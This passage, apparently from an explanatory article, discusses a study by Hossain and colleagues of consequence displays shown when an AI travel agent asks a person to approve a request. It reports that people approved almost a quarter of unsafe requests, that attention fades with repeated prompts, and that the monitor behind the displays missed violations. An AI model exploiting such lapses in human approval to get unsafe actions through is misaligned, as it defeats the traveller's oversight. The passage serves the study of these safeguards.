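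That calculation takes its detection rates from a study in which half the requests were unsafe. A traveller whose agent is nearly always right will probably read less carefully, as people do with other repeated prompts, and no study has shown that any display prevents this. Even under the study's favourable conditions, people with the best display approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

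No one has tested what happens when the display is wrong, either. In Hossain's study every statement about the consequences was correct, but the monitor that would have to produce such statements missed some violations. Hossain and colleagues propose giving people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and counting how many they catch. For now, the traveller should compare the date and total in the prompt with the airline's page before she pays.
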